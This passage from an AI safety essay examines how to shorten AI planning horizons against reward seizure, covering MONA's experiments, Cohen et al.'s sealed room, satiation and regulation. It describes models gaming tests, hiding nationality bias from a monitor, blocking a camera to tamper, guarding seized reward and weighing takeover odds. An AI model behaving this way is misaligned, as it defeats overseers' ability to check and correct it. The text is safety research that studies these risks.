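The restoring effect would probably disappear once the AI had seized its reward. Policy gradient methods learn from differences in reward between attempts. If every attempt gets the maximum, there are no differences, and on average the updates no longer push the model towards a short horizon or any other trait.

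Training could even start to favour defending the reward. Suppose many copies of the AI still receive updates based on the seized reward, and people sometimes cut off the reward of a few. Only the copies that lost control would then score low, so the updates would reinforce whatever helped the others keep control. Copies that at first did nothing could learn to guard their reward throughout an episode, and would do so again in each new one. A copy that wanted only its current reward would have no reason to stop these updates, because they take effect after its episode ends.

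## Shortening the horizon on purpose, and what it costs

Developers who want an AI to have a short horizon need to give it one before it seizes its reward, because training after that may reinforce whatever protects the reward. The method with the most experimental support is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025).

### Rewarding one step at a time

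Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action partly for rewards that arrive later in the episode. MONA reinforces it only for the reward at that step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. An agent can still learn preparatory work, but only if the overseer understands its purpose. If a harmless-looking action sets up a trick three steps later, the reward for the trick doesn't reinforce the action.

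Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives an agent an incentive to control its current state and rewards, but not later ones. This removes the training incentive to seize control of its reward over several steps. It also removes the incentive to guard the reward once seized, since giving up reward now to protect the next hour's reward would only lower the current score.

If an agent can seize control of its reward in one step, such as by overwriting it with a single command, MONA will reinforce that step unless the overseer disapproves strongly enough. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small to do unacceptable damage, which could severely constrain a very capable system.

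In the first of three MONA experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It got one reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered little of the problem, and another for the share of its own tests that its code passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA version had the same two rewards, but the reward for the code had no effect on how the model learned to write tests. Its code sorted the list properly, and it did better on held-out tests despite earning less measured reward.

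In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than that. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for references to nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

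### Varying the horizon in a gridworld

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to an AI seizing its reward. An agent on a 4×4 grid gets 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But it can push one box in front of the camera and then deliver both. The second box adds as many points as 100 steps take away, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever there is time to deliver both boxes.

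Farquhar and colleagues calculated how agents with planning horizons from 1 to 50 steps would behave. They based the approval score on how good each state would be for an agent that behaved as intended. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did not tamper with the camera. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without tampering.

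The safe horizon also depended on how hard tampering was. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent had to use one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started tampering. This is encouraging, but to choose a safe horizon for a real system, a developer would have to know the quickest way to tamper with it.

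The researchers also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the figures from their published data. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the network tampered in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Farquhar and colleagues also took a network that always tampered and used MONA to train it to deliver a single box instead.

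These results depended on an approval score calculated from a perfect solution to the task. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to tampering. In the best run, the agent never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath mostly ran each set-up only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to tamper, so the result is weak evidence about safety. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the tampering back.

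### Why MONA comes with no guarantee

A longer horizon does not always bring more reward, so developers cannot assume that shortening it trades performance for safety. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that chooses once between an upper and a lower path. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce these totals. The upper path is then better by 2 after one step, worse by 18 after two, and better by 182 after all three.

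A short-sighted agent can get into a position to tamper in the same accidental way. If moving a box in front of the camera happened to bring immediate reward, the agent would do it without any plan, and might then be close enough to the second delivery to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate planning, because multi-step tricks that look good to people are hard to find by chance.

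If the horizon is several steps long, rewards beyond it can still influence what the agent learns now. The agent's next few actions affect its reward within the current window, but it will choose those actions with later windows in mind. A model may also tamper for reasons that this training never rewarded, such as a character it acquired earlier.

### Ngo's case against training on approval

In 2020, before MONA, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training on approval makes an agent less useful without making it much safer. His first point is that approval requires the overseer to know more. A developer only has to recognise a win to reward an agent for winning at Go, but an overseer who approves each move has to know which moves lead to wins. Similarly, a developer can wait for the reply to an email before rewarding the agent that sent it, while an overseer has to judge the email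 immediately.

The second point is mathematical. Suppose the overseer gives action a in state s an approval score M(s, a). There is then an ordinary reward function for which M is exactly the long-term value of each action:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If an action scores 8 and the best action after it scores 10, the equivalent reward at γ = 0.9 is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time behaves just like an agent that maximises this reward over the long term. If the overseer approves of whatever leads to high profits in ten years, an agent that maximises only immediate approval still has to work out which actions will do that.

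Ngo also thinks approval leaves room for manipulation. In one example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the whole book would contain propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest, is swayed by the predicted propaganda, and approves. Ngo thinks the prediction could be detailed enough to persuade. An overseer who can approve the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before they are needed must be able to predict in great detail, and Ngo expects persuasion to require less detail than engineering.

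Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training does not necessarily produce a mind that thinks myopically, but defended it on the grounds that mistakes do less harm. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one available. A small error in approval is unlikely to do that, because a person would have to approve of the steps. In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points, which somebody judging its actions would not have approved of.

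Alex Turner objected that the equation proves too much, since some reward function also fits an agent that acts at random, and such an agent doesn't seek power. Turner added that a dangerous plan would require many separate approvals to fit together. Ngo replied that they would fit together if the overseer wanted results, because gaining power helps to get results. The remaining disagreement was mainly about whether an overseer can judge actions without predicting their consequences. Shah thought it could, especially if the overseer is more capable than the agent, perhaps because other AIs help it or debate the options in front of it.

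The MONA experiments give some support to both sides. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent went back to hiding the nationality in its tone, although training still optimised one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its outcome. They are wary even of prediction markets, because traders might foresee that a trick will score well without revealing the trick. When approval didn't depend on outcomes, the agent stopped tampering even though the overseer's judgement was crude. But these tasks were easy to judge, and nobody has tested MONA on anything like Ngo's rocket.

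MONA's drawback is clearest when the best action looks wrong. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained the agent not to play it. MONA can still produce an agent better than its overseer. If the approval score is an expert's accurate estimate of how well the expert would do from each state, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advise against using MONA on today's systems, because they think monitoring is enough for now.

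### Keeping the operator in the room

Another way to shorten the horizon is to ensure an agent's actions can't affect the outside world until its rewards are final. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens. The episode also has a time limit.

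The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode. To gain power outside the room, it would have to persuade the operator to do something after leaving, but its rewards would be fixed by then, so it has no motive to gain that power, however intelligent it is. It could still try to seize its reward inside the room, for example by deceiving the operator, and it has a reason to keep the operator there until the time limit. In an eight-hour episode in the room, the AI from the numerical example would accept a risk of at most about 0.035% to protect its reward, and only from threats inside the room.

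This argument assumes that the agent knows its rewards are final. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might instead believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever changed that number, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. An agent with the second belief could try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the number. This is again the problem of revisable rewards, which shortening the episode doesn't solve.

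Their solution makes the agent favour models of the world that treat everything outside the room as frozen during an episode. Each extra unit of memory a model uses during an episode multiplies its initial probability by a number β below 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more units starts out about a thousand times less likely. Keeping track of the outside world should take extra memory, so the agent should come to reject models in which outside events affect its current reward.

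Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually rejects all such models for good approaches 1. The proof assumes that:

- the agent's starting set of models includes a true description of the world
- any sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous feature needs more memory than the true one
- nobody has tampered with the computer

The set-up also requires that no information can leak out of the room. Cohen and colleagues support the assumption about memory with their finding that successful agents on a public set of benchmark tasks used more memory in larger environments, but this evidence is suggestive at best.

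The result covers only what happens eventually, and an agent could do a lot of damage before then. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers an informal argument that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The room doesn't depend on that algorithm, but an agent confined to it couldn't do most of what companies now want from agents, such as running code on live systems. It could still work as an adviser, and Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it for a solution in one episode and for the best argument against that solution in the next.

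### Smaller tasks and cheap satisfaction

A developer can shorten episodes without a sealed room by dividing a project into tasks with separate scores. In the numerical example, dividing a one-year episode into ten-hour episodes reduces the largest risk the AI would accept at the start of an episode from 33% to 0.045%. The AI also has less time to seize anything. But no score then covers the whole project, so the developer again has to rely on an overseer's approval, and a design choice that causes trouble in the sixth month goes unpunished unless the overseer foresees it.

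The 2026 proposal to satiate AIs such as Alex tries to remove the motive for seizing control by giving a cooperative AI nearly all the reward it wants, without changing its time horizon. Developers might add a small bonus for good work. If the AI wants its behaviour reinforced, they can calculate an update to its weights and never deploy the updated model. Doing this for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the AI.

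Developers would find out how much payment is enough by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something it wants more, then raising the payment until it stopped gambling. In an informal trial of two conversations, Claude 4.6 Opus generally denied having such preferences. It reluctantly picked a charitable donation in one conversation and refused to choose in the other. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model known to seek reward.

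A short horizon helps because the AI then needs better odds to attempt a takeover. Suppose the developers pay the AI 1 unit per hour and have a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of ending the arrangement for good. A takeover is a gamble on removing that risk and making the payments permanent. An AI that counts only the next three hours would attempt it only if its chance of success was above 99.99%. The threshold falls to 67% for an AI that weights every hour of the next year equally, and to 1% for one with a 114-year horizon.

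Preferences about a single task are also easier to test, because developers can make the AI a real offer on each of a thousand tasks and see what it chooses. If it wants its weights stored permanently, developers can make that decision only once, so they would have to rely on what the AI says about hypothetical cases.

Satiation is riskier if the AI also wants something bigger. Suppose reward makes up 90% of what it cares about and long-term power 10%, and a failed takeover would lose it both. A satiated AI would accept at most a 10% risk of failure, while one that expected only half the available reward would accept up to 55%. Satiation therefore makes an open takeover less attractive, but it doesn't deter sabotage that nobody is likely to notice. And once the AI's reward is nearly assured, its interest in power has more influence on what it does. Those who favour satiation think it is probably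 a bad idea for such an AI. If the other 10% were a genuine wish to help, they would expect satiation to make the AI safer and less inclined to cheat.

The AI might also work less hard. Desire for reward may keep it trying after its code has failed the tests ten times. Developers could train it to work hard even when satisfied, but this might teach it to want more than they can easily provide.

### Commercial pressure and limits on long-term planners

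A developer who shortens the horizon may lose customers to competitors who don't. Training episodes already last for hours, and a coding task with 300 tool calls would need 300 approvals under MONA, compared with one run of the test suite under ordinary training. Developers who compare models by measured reward can also choose the wrong one. In the test-writing experiment, the version that cheated scored higher.

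The milestone method's success on household tasks shows that splitting up credit doesn't always make an agent perform worse. But that method rewards actual progress, and MONA excludes that kind of feedback.

If the safer option puts a developer at a disadvantage, regulation could require it of every developer. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. They want to restrict building such agents because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger, since a capable long-term planner has reason to deceive its testers. Of all these measures, only this restriction would prevent a seizure by ensuring that the agent is never built.

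Bengio and Michael Cohen repeated the warning in 2025, but developers have since moved towards longer tasks. *Position* (2025) suggests another basis for regulation, the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. It argues that these sequences have advantages over impact measures that require observing the state of the agent's environment.

Any legal limit on planning would need to define the horizon in a way that developers couldn't easily evade. A minimum discount rate would not be enough unless the rule also fixed the length of a step. A limit on episode length would have to cover every transcript that shares a reward, as well as any selection between versions of the model. Even then, it would limit only the training horizon, not the trained model's horizon.
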